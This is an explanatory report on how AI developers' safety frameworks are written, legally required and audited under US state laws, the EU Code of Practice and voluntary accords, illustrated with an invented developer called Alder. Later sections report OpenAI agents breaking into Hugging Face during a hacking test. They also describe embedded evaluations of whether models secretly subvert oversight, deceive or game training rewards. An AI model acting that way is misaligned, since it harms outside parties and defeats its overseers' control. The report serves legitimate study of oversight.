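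The payroll firm's management wrote the *control objectives*, the goals its controls were supposed to achieve, such as preventing unauthorised changes to pay records. A "Type I" report covered the design of the controls on a particular date, while a "Type II" report also covered whether they had worked over a period of months.

Letting a firm choose its own objectives was sensible under SAS 70 because the intended readers were auditors with access to the full report, who could notice if an important objective was missing. But data centres and software companies began to advertise themselves as "SAS 70 certified", often to customers who cared about security and had never seen the objectives. SAS 70 did not provide for a certificate, and a company could receive a report that found no problems but barely covered security.

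The AICPA replaced these reports around 2011 with a family of reports called SOC. A SOC 1 report keeps the original purpose of helping customers' financial auditors. Management still specifies the control objectives, and the auditor must consider whether they are reasonable. A SOC 2 report is for readers who care about security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. It uses the Trust Services Criteria, which the AICPA maintains, so a company can't leave out a security criterion because it would fail to meet it. The company still designs its own controls to meet the criteria.

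The AICPA kept company-written objectives for reports to expert readers with a narrow purpose, and used common criteria for reports with a broader readership. Reports on AI safety frameworks have both kinds of reader. A regulator's specialists could examine a developer's thresholds in detail, but most customers and members of the public will only hear whether the developer passed.

### Putting two promises through the test

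An auditor must decide whether each clause a developer asks it to check is a suitable criterion. One such clause might be Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", the kind of wording that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers impossible to audit meaningfully. Another might be Alder's limit of 70 on its biology quiz.

| | "May also solicit external expert input" | "Will not release a model that scores above 70" |
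|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Fails, because the company complies whether or not it consults anyone | Passes for readers who want to know if Alder keeps its word, but not for those who want to know if its models are dangerous |
| Completeness | Fails, because it doesn't define an expert or specify when to consult one | Fails until Alder specifies which version it tests, with which tools and how many times |
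| Reliability | Passes, but only because every auditor would have to find compliance | Passes once Alder has specified the test conditions |
| Neutrality | Fails, because the only possible finding is favourable | Passes if Alder fixed the questions and the limit without tailoring them to its models |
| Understandability | Doubtful, because readers may mistake a permission for a promise | Passes if the report explains that Alder chose the limit |

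Reliability, meaning agreement among auditors, isn't worth much by itself, because auditors will agree perfectly about compliance with a clause that nobody can break.

An auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied with the first clause, but readers would learn nothing from that. The auditor could instead ask the company to replace the clause with one it could break, such as "will obtain written advice from two outside specialists before deciding that a model is below a threshold". If the company refuses, the auditor could leave the clause out and give assurance on the rest of the framework. The IAASB allows assurance on the parts of a subject that have suitable criteria, although the report may need to make clear that it doesn't cover everything. The auditor could also agree only to count consultations, and report that the company consulted outside experts on two of its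 three models. That would be a factual finding without an opinion, and readers would learn more from it than from a clean report on the original wording.

The second clause can support an opinion once Alder has filled the gaps. Suppose Alder released three models in 2026, with scores of 55, 61 and 69. With enough evidence, the auditor could give reasonable assurance that Alder complied with its limit in all material respects. In a limited assurance report, the auditor would state that nothing had come to their attention to suggest that Alder had not complied. In either report, the auditor would have to alert readers that the criterion serves a specific purpose and that the information may not be suitable for another one.

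The score of 69 needs more attention. In an example from the IAASB, the criteria permit an error rate of 10% and the auditor's test finds 9%. The IAASB suggests that further work may be necessary because the result is so close to the limit. Suppose Alder's quiz consists of 100 questions drawn at random from a large pool, and the model can answer 69% of the pool. Chance alone would give it a score of 71 or more on over a third of such quizzes. Alder could rerun the quiz until the model passed, unless its framework specifies how many attempts count. The auditor should ask for all the logs and might repeat the test with fresh questions.

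An adequacy review would still need to judge whether 70 is the right limit. The second clause is much better than the first because Alder could fail it, but a precise number can make a poor test look more scientific than it is.

All of this assumes that the auditor can reject a clause. If Alder's contract instructs the auditor to take the framework as given, the auditor can't make the judgment that ISAE 3000 requires. Alder would have to drop the instruction or settle for agreed-upon procedures. The same issue arises when audits are compulsory, and Illinois's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" doesn't by itself establish whether the auditor can reject clauses. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to define evaluation metrics and criteria themselves, instead of only validating the approaches that companies have selected. Professional standards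 don't require this. Under ISAE 3000, a company may write its own criteria as long as the auditor can refuse to use them.

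## What must a developer's safety framework contain by law?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework covering ten topics and to follow it. None of these laws sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. The European Union comes closer to setting one, because it requires developers to justify the level of risk they accept, and a regulator can read the justification.

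### Which developers the laws cover

California's SB 53 came first and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its list of required topics is now in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using "the same core regulatory template".

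| | Who is covered | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | The same | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois | The same | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | The same as New York |
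| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, and 10²⁶ is a hundred trillion trillion of them. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

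Because of the revenue threshold, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little can train an equally capable model without writing a framework. The state laws still require it to publish basic information about each model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The European threshold applies regardless of revenue. It is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to ISMS.online's *What's in the New EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

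### What the state laws require

The ten topics all concern *catastrophic risk*, which the three states define in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
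- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, by a model with no meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

This threshold is much lower than the 10,000 deaths or $100 billion that Alaga and colleagues use for a catastrophe. But the second item is narrower than it may seem, because a model that helps human hackers attack a power grid isn't acting without human oversight. A framework can apparently cover everything the state laws require without addressing that danger.

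California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" the ten topics. Illinois uses the same wording. New York requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them.

All three laws require the developer to describe an approach and then follow it, but the developer chooses the approach. For example, on the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, Alder, the invented developer with the biology quiz, might write, "Alder consults outside experts when it considers this useful." That describes an approach. Arguably, so does "Alder does not currently use third parties," although the opposite reading is also plausible, since it would be odd to list "using third parties" as a topic if developers didn't have to use any.

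### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't itself require a safety framework. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models adequately secure. Unlike the American lists, these duties require providers to address the risk, not just describe their approach to it.

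The framework comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. They can also use other methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but it still has the duties in Article 55. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

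A developer that signs the Code must write a framework containing:

- the points at which it will run lighter tests during a model's life, with reasons
- its criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, with reasons
- the safeguards it would need at each *risk tier*, the Code's version of a capability threshold
- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far
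- whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model
- who is responsible for assessing and mitigating the risks
- how it will update the framework

The Code also requires a general description of how the developer will assess and mitigate risk under the whole chapter. METR (2025), in an example framework, interprets this to mean that a developer's framework must cover five commitments in addition to the items listed above, from identifying risks to securing the model.

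The next table compares the American topics with the Code. "Describe" means the developer must describe its own approach. "Have" means the rules require a particular step or safeguard, but the developer may decide how far it goes. "Level" means the rules specify how good or how fast the step or safeguard must be.

| Topic | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Describe | Level: the framework must be "state-of-the-art" |
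| Capability thresholds | Describe | Have: measurable risk tiers, with reasons |
| Mitigations | Describe | Have: safeguards for each tier |
| Decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | Describe | Have: a full risk assessment before release, and more safeguards if the risk isn't acceptable |
| Third-party assessment | Describe (Illinois also requires a yearly audit) | Have: independent outside evaluations, with exceptions |
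| Security of unreleased model weights | Describe | Have: a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state |
| Incident response | Describe. Level: report within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Have: processes to track and document serious incidents. Level: send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm |
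| Internal governance | Describe | Have: defined responsibilities for managing risk, appropriate resources and a healthy risk culture |
| Risks from internal use | Describe. Level: send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Have: a framework that takes account of models the developer uses itself |
| Updates | Describe. Level: review the framework yearly, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Describe. Level: assess the framework at least yearly, and send new versions to the regulator within five business days |

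### Do the laws fix topics but not levels?

These laws are often said to fix the topics a framework must cover but not the level of safety it must reach, and for the American laws this is almost exactly right. Every level in their column of the table is a deadline or a schedule. An auditor could use these to check whether Alder reported an incident on time, but not to judge whether Alder should withhold models that score above 70 or above 40. A limit of 95 would cover the topic of thresholds equally well.

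The definition of catastrophic risk comes closest to an exception, because it sets how severe a harm has to be. It also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't say how likely the harm has to be, and the laws give no probability at which a developer has to hold back a model.

This was deliberate. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature states that it intends "to create more transparency" and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. New York came closer to setting a limit on risk. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments later replaced the whole article and removed that clause.

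New York's act still stands out for requiring detail and for the powers of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules to implement the act. Detail would help an auditor, even though it doesn't make a framework strict. Alder, for example, would probably have to explain which version of a model takes the quiz, and with what tools. The office may also consider extra reporting and publication requirements. It seems doubtful that it could use those powers to tell Alder where to set its limit, since they concern information rather than safety levels.

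The EU Code has more exceptions. One is that the developer has to justify its criteria for acceptable risk. Alder has no reasons to give for its limit, so its framework would fall short even if Alder followed it carefully. A developer that signs the Code must send its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. The Office can then judge whether the reasons are convincing.

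The Code also requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached yet.

Finally, the framework has to be state of the art, so the standard is partly external. The AI Office could compare Alder's multiple-choice quiz with the practical laboratory tests that other developers use. But if no developer has a good test for some danger, a poor test may be state of the art. The standard also works better for testing methods, where experts can compare results, than for deciding how much risk to accept.

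The Code sets some minimum levels but no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The developer decides what risk is acceptable, but it must give reasons, and its decision is subject to the AI Office's view of them.

The Code also requires signatories to assess whether their framework is adequate for their models' risks and whether they have followed it. They must do this at least every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if they have reason to think that something has gone wrong. The assessment must consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months, and list every instance of non-adherence with the reasons for it. It covers what an outside reviewer would want to know about adequacy and compliance, but the developer carries it out itself.

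### How a promise becomes enforceable

Before these laws, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. The state laws make the framework a legal duty by requiring the company to "comply with" it. Suppose Alder's revenue has grown past $500 million, and it releases a model that scored 75 after publishing a promise not to release any that scores above 70. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, Alder is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. The state doesn't have to show that the model hurt anyone or that 70 was a sensible limit.

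A developer that leaves out one of the ten topics can also face a penalty, because it has failed to publish a compliant document, but there is no penalty for a weak approach to all ten. Of the four things an audit can assess, the state laws enforce coverage and compliance, but not adequacy or outcome.

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois also expressly rule out a private right of action, while California has no comparable clause. If Alder's wording is ambiguous, a court could decide what it means. The court would then be the independent judge of interpretation that Gallagher complained was missing, but it would rule only after the release.

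The penalties are small relative to the companies' annual revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The penalties apply per violation, so the total could be larger if, for example, each model release counted separately, but the laws don't define what counts as one violation. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is much larger, but it applies to breaches of the AI Act. To fine a signatory that ignored its framework, the Commission would have to show that it had failed in one of its duties under the Act.

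#### The ban on misleading statements

All three states also forbid large developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Alder would break this rule if it announced that it had tested every release when it knew it had skipped two, but not if it published a weak test and described it accurately.

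The ban on false statements is broader than the duty to follow the framework, because it also covers statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk in general. If a company keeps one document for the law and another, more ambitious one for the public, as Anthropic has done, a false claim about either could be illegal. It is less clear whether the company must also comply with the more ambitious one. The laws define a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a court might decide that the ambitious document qualifies whatever the company calls it.

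Outsiders will have some evidence to check such claims against. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it did under its framework, their results, how far third parties were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

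#### Changing the promise

A developer can change its framework at any time without approval or advance notice. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For example, Alder could raise its limit from 70 to 85 on 1 March, release a model that scored 80 on 2 March, and publish the new limit on 31 March.

Alder would be taking a legal risk, because its website would have shown the old limit on the day of the release. The attorney general might argue that the published version was still in force, or that leaving it online was misleading. Alder could avoid this risk by publishing the new limit on 1 March. The rule therefore makes it visible when a company weakens its framework, but doesn't prevent it. Readers can compare the company's reasons for the change with its timing, which is hard when a company replaces a document without telling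 anyone.

The European Commission's Code similarly requires a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The developer must confirm the framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The Code also requires developers to update the framework so that it stays at least state of the art, so a developer that lowers a limit has more to explain in Europe than in California.

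### The incentive to promise less

These laws penalise developers for breaking the commitments in their frameworks or leaving out a required topic, but not for making weak commitments. This gives developers a reason to commit to less than they intend to do.

Suppose Alder normally retests its models within a week of updating them. Its framework could commit it to retesting "within seven days" or "as appropriate". Alder would do the same work either way, but only "within seven days" exposes it to a penalty if it finishes a retest nine days after an update. A lawyer who reviews the draft will suggest "as appropriate", even if everyone at Alder is committed to safety.

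The effect of penalties is more complicated for promises that are expensive to keep. Suppose Alder is considering a promise to delay any model that fails its quiz. Making the promise is worth $2 million to Alder (an invented figure) because some customers insist on one. Keeping it would cost Alder sales. The expected cost of breaking it is the combined cost of the penalty and the damage to Alder's reputation, multiplied by the chance that someone finds out. If Alder cares only about money, it will make the promise when the cheaper option costs less than $2 million.

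| Cost of keeping the promise | Expected cost of breaking it | What Alder does |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | Makes the promise and breaks it |
| $5 million | $3 million | Doesn't make the promise |
| $1.5 million | $1 million | Makes the promise and breaks it |
| $1.5 million | $3 million | Makes the promise and keeps it |

In the table, a higher penalty for breaking promises makes Alder keep the cheap promise and stop making the expensive one. Readers are better off in both cases, because they no longer trust a promise that Alder would have broken. But in the expensive case Alder still doesn't delay the dangerous model, and raising the penalty further won't change this. If the public wants precautions that cost a developer more than it gains from them, the law has to require them directly, which fits Coglianese and Lazer's analysis of firms that plan for their own risks.

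It is unclear how strong this incentive is in practice. A $1 million penalty probably wouldn't persuade a company to give up a launch worth $50 million, so it probably wouldn't deter the company from promising to give one up either. Bad publicity and a lawsuit that exposes internal documents may matter more. Anthropic's thinner compliance document is what one would expect if the company were responding to this incentive, but one document from one company is weak evidence.

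Some parts of the laws discourage vague or weak frameworks. A developer can't leave out a difficult topic. New York's requirement for detail makes it riskier to write "as appropriate". A developer that weakens its framework must publish its reasons. A company that wants a single document for New York and the EU has to meet the Code's requirement for justified thresholds, although it is free to write a separate document for each.

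### Could federal law replace the state lists?

The Trump administration's executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the New York and California laws could be prime targets. The administration has also published a policy framework that calls for federal law to override state AI laws, including those that regulate "AI development".

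Neither document changes what a safety framework must contain. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers have to follow the states' requirements unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside verifiers would review whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, which the state laws do not require. The act was still a bill when Fortune covered it in 2026. If Congress passed it in that form, a developer could comply with its own framework and still fail the review.

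California and New York let a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of their own rules on reporting incidents, but not instead of their rules on frameworks. In Illinois, a developer that meets a federal law or guidance document designated by the state's emergency management agency counts as complying with the whole Illinois act, including the ten topics. To qualify, the federal rules must require audits and incident reports at least as strict as Illinois's, and must aim to reduce catastrophic risk in ways that are "substantially equivalent". They don't have to contain the same list of topics, so Illinois could accept a federal standard with different minimum contents.

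## Which audits of AI developers exist or are required, and what do they measure against?

Illinois is the only US state that requires AI developers to undergo independent audits, and the duty doesn't start until 2028. Other outside checks have already begun, but they cover models, tests and safeguards, so a company could do well in them without having followed its safety framework.

| | Illinois audit | White House Accord | OpenAI's embedded assessments |
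|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | An independent auditor hired by the developer | An external auditor or evaluator | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Yardstick | One section of the law, which includes the duty to follow the developer's own framework | Whether the company's controls work "as intended" | Particular claims and questions about OpenAI's models, tests and monitoring |
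| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Left open | Negotiated with OpenAI |
| Who pays | The developer | Left open | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Left open; findings go to a board committee | Reports by the assessors, subject to redactions |

### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The Act sets a date for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the report, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

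The report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and advice on improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power
- who did the audit, what they looked at and how, and any conflicts of interest

The Act does not define "substantially" or "material". Suppose Alder, the invented developer, once retests a model two days later than its framework requires. One auditor might list this as a material deviation and another might leave it out, and both could conclude that Alder had substantially complied.

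The audit required by the Illinois Act covers "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of risk from internal use, and misleading statements. The duty to report serious incidents is in Section 15, so an auditor apparently wouldn't have to check whether a developer reported an incident on time, unless the developer's framework promised that it would. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

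### Can the Illinois auditor say that a framework is too weak?

For the most part, the audit does not assess whether a developer's framework is strict enough, because Section 10 leaves that to the developer. The word "adequacy" appears among the ten topics that a framework must cover, but it refers to the developer's own review of its mitigations before a release. The auditor can check that Alder did the review its framework describes, but Alder decides what counts as adequate. Even the auditor's recommendations are supposed to be about "ensuring compliance".

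Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes AI audits more ambitiously, as verifying that risk mitigations actually work. Under the Illinois text, whether an audit does this depends on what the developer promised. If Alder's framework commits it to a filter that blocks 95% of requests for help with pathogens, the auditor has to check whether the filter achieves that rate, but if the framework only commits Alder to installing a filter, the auditor only has to check that one is installed. Developers who promise results therefore get a more searching audit than those who promise procedures, which gives developers another reason to promise procedures.

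The Act sets no standard for assessing internal controls, so the auditor has to judge their quality. For example, an auditor could reasonably criticise Alder if the employee who can stop a launch reports to someone whose bonus depends on the launch. That would be a judgment about how well Alder enforces its rules, and the rules could still be poor.

The audit covers Section 10's ban on misleading statements, which may let the auditor consider the quality of a developer's tests. If Alder announced that its quiz "rules out" dangerous help with biology, an auditor might conclude that this was materially misleading because a multiple-choice quiz can't rule that out. To reach that conclusion, the auditor would have to judge how good the quiz is. Alder could rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, or avoid the problem by claiming less for the quiz.

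The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't name any. American accountants normally use the first term for their standards on auditing financial statements, so the requirement doesn't clearly bring in ISAE 3000's test for whether criteria are suitable.

So the auditor must judge compliance and may occasionally have to judge substance. Section 10 lists only what the report must include, so an auditor could add an opinion on adequacy. But the developer negotiates the contract and has little reason to pay for that opinion.

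### How independent the Illinois auditor is

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services. Section 10 doesn't require the developer to change auditors after a set number of years, and no government body has to approve the choice.

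The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted with people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. This is a fairly low bar. An accounting firm that had hired a few such specialists for earlier work could probably meet it.

The right of access is stronger. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act refers to "materials" and has no specific provision for interviewing staff or testing models, so an auditor who wanted to do either might have to argue that it was necessary.

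### New York and California

Audit requirements have been hard to pass elsewhere. New York dropped a similar one from the RAISE Act, and California legislators removed one from an earlier draft of SB 53. As Cooley notes, neither law as enacted requires independent audits.

In September 2026, California legislated on independent verification organisations (SB 813) and a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405). A registry could help readers find out who an auditor is, which Illinois leaves to the audit report. But a registered auditor could still be checking Alder against a quiz limit that Alder set itself.

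Outside Illinois, audits of companies' safety frameworks are mostly voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Meta establish auditing mechanisms for its safety framework.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

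The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces wording under which an outside assessor checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what they are intended to do, so it writes this criterion itself too. Suppose Alder intends its filter to block any request that names a dangerous pathogen. The filter does this every time, but it lets through requests that describe the pathogen without naming it. An assessor who stuck to the wording would have to conclude that the filter is operating as intended.

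A safety framework is at least public, whereas a company may record what its controls are meant to do only in internal files, or not at all. The Accord does commit the companies to meet and establish standards and best practices. These might eventually provide criteria that no single company controls, although the industry would still be writing them.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, one might hire the firm that helped design its controls.

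Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm would benefit if companies had to use accredited assessors. But the gap she describes is real, as anyone can check in the text. Her remedies, which include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality review, would make it harder to buy a friendly assessment. They would do little about the words "as intended", since a qualified assessor with no conflicts would still be comparing Alder's filter with Alder's intentions. She also wants assessors to use "defined criteria", but a company can define its own.

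### Evaluators who work inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access to nonpublic models and records. The idea gained support after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

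In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. Anthropic has an agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm. OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

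| Assessor | What it examines | Scale or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Alignment (whether models behave as their developer wants) and monitoring, mainly during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
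| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception, manipulation and gaming of the training reward | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These evaluators do a different job from framework auditors. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such evaluations as additional evidence for claims about what models can do and how well the safeguards work. An auditor would check whether Alder ran its quiz before the launch, while an evaluator would assess whether the model can help a beginner make a pathogen, and could ignore the quiz and use a better test.

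Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight, whether tests can provoke them into doing so, whether they do so when OpenAI uses them internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI agreed to these questions, but it can't pass by citing a threshold it set in its Preparedness Framework, so the evaluators depend less on the company's own criteria.

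Evaluation and auditing do overlap. Apollo notes that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model, and an evaluator who checks whether monitoring covers every use of a model is doing something close to an audit. Transluce will examine the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests, which amounts to an adequacy review of one part of the company's safety work. But none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework.

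#### How much the evaluators can see

Critics say the access falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

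Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but some of the article's evidence comes from the assessors' own announcements. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

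OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors and of OpenAI doing this voluntarily, but thinks it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge, which seems right. A pilot can still be useful, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

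An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to the materials but will audit the developer against criteria that the developer largely wrote.

### Who may publish what an outsider finds

OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol before the report's publication in June 2026. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would look only for confidential information, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions. But METR (2026) said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the evaluation therefore shouldn't be treated as "robust formal oversight".

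Under the November agreements, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms thezvi quotes. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

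Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction could matter a lot because Apollo's argument for embedding was that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, long before a release. Those risks would show up first in the models that the public report won't cover. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, though the public has to trust that it will.

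An evaluator's right to say that a developer withheld something helps readers interpret missing reports. Suppose 100 developers hire evaluators, who find serious problems at 30 of them. If those 30 developers can quietly hold back the reports, the public sees 70 good ones and can't tell whether the missing reports were withheld or are unfinished. If evaluators can announce that a company withheld something, readers know which companies to suspect, although a company may have had good reasons, such as protecting a security detail. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

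In Illinois, the developer publishes the audit report and decides what to redact, under the same rules as for its other published documents. Section 10 gives the auditor no say in this. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so it may be hard for anyone outside the company to tell whether a redaction was justified. Another part of the Act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to sometimes obtain one.

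Developers will have reasons to redact heavily. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and serve as evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets companies keep some communications with their lawyers confidential.

### Reviews that outsiders have already done

Most published outside reviews of AI developers are about models or particular incidents. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations done in partnership with developers, including GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR also reviews developers' risk assessments, in which a company argues that the danger from its models is low or manageable. These reviews are closer to a framework audit, because frameworks usually require such assessments. But a reviewer can find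 the argument convincing without checking whether the company followed its framework's other rules.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved deeper access to a developer. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. They were trying to understand what OpenAI's agents had done and why, not whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

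Published reports of the yearly compliance checks that Anthropic and G42 promised are hard to find. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect, so they can fix problems early. Illinois's publication rules wouldn't apply to a trial, so a developer that did badly could keep the result private.

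## How demanding are the safety frameworks that developers have written?

Most safety frameworks require little of the companies that wrote them, according to the researchers who have read them most closely. Companies tend to be specific about procedures, such as who reviews a test result, but much vaguer about how dangerous a model would have to be before they held it back.

In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric for grading safety frameworks, with seven criteria and 21 indicators, but they didn't apply it to the frameworks that existed then. Others have since graded or compared the frameworks.

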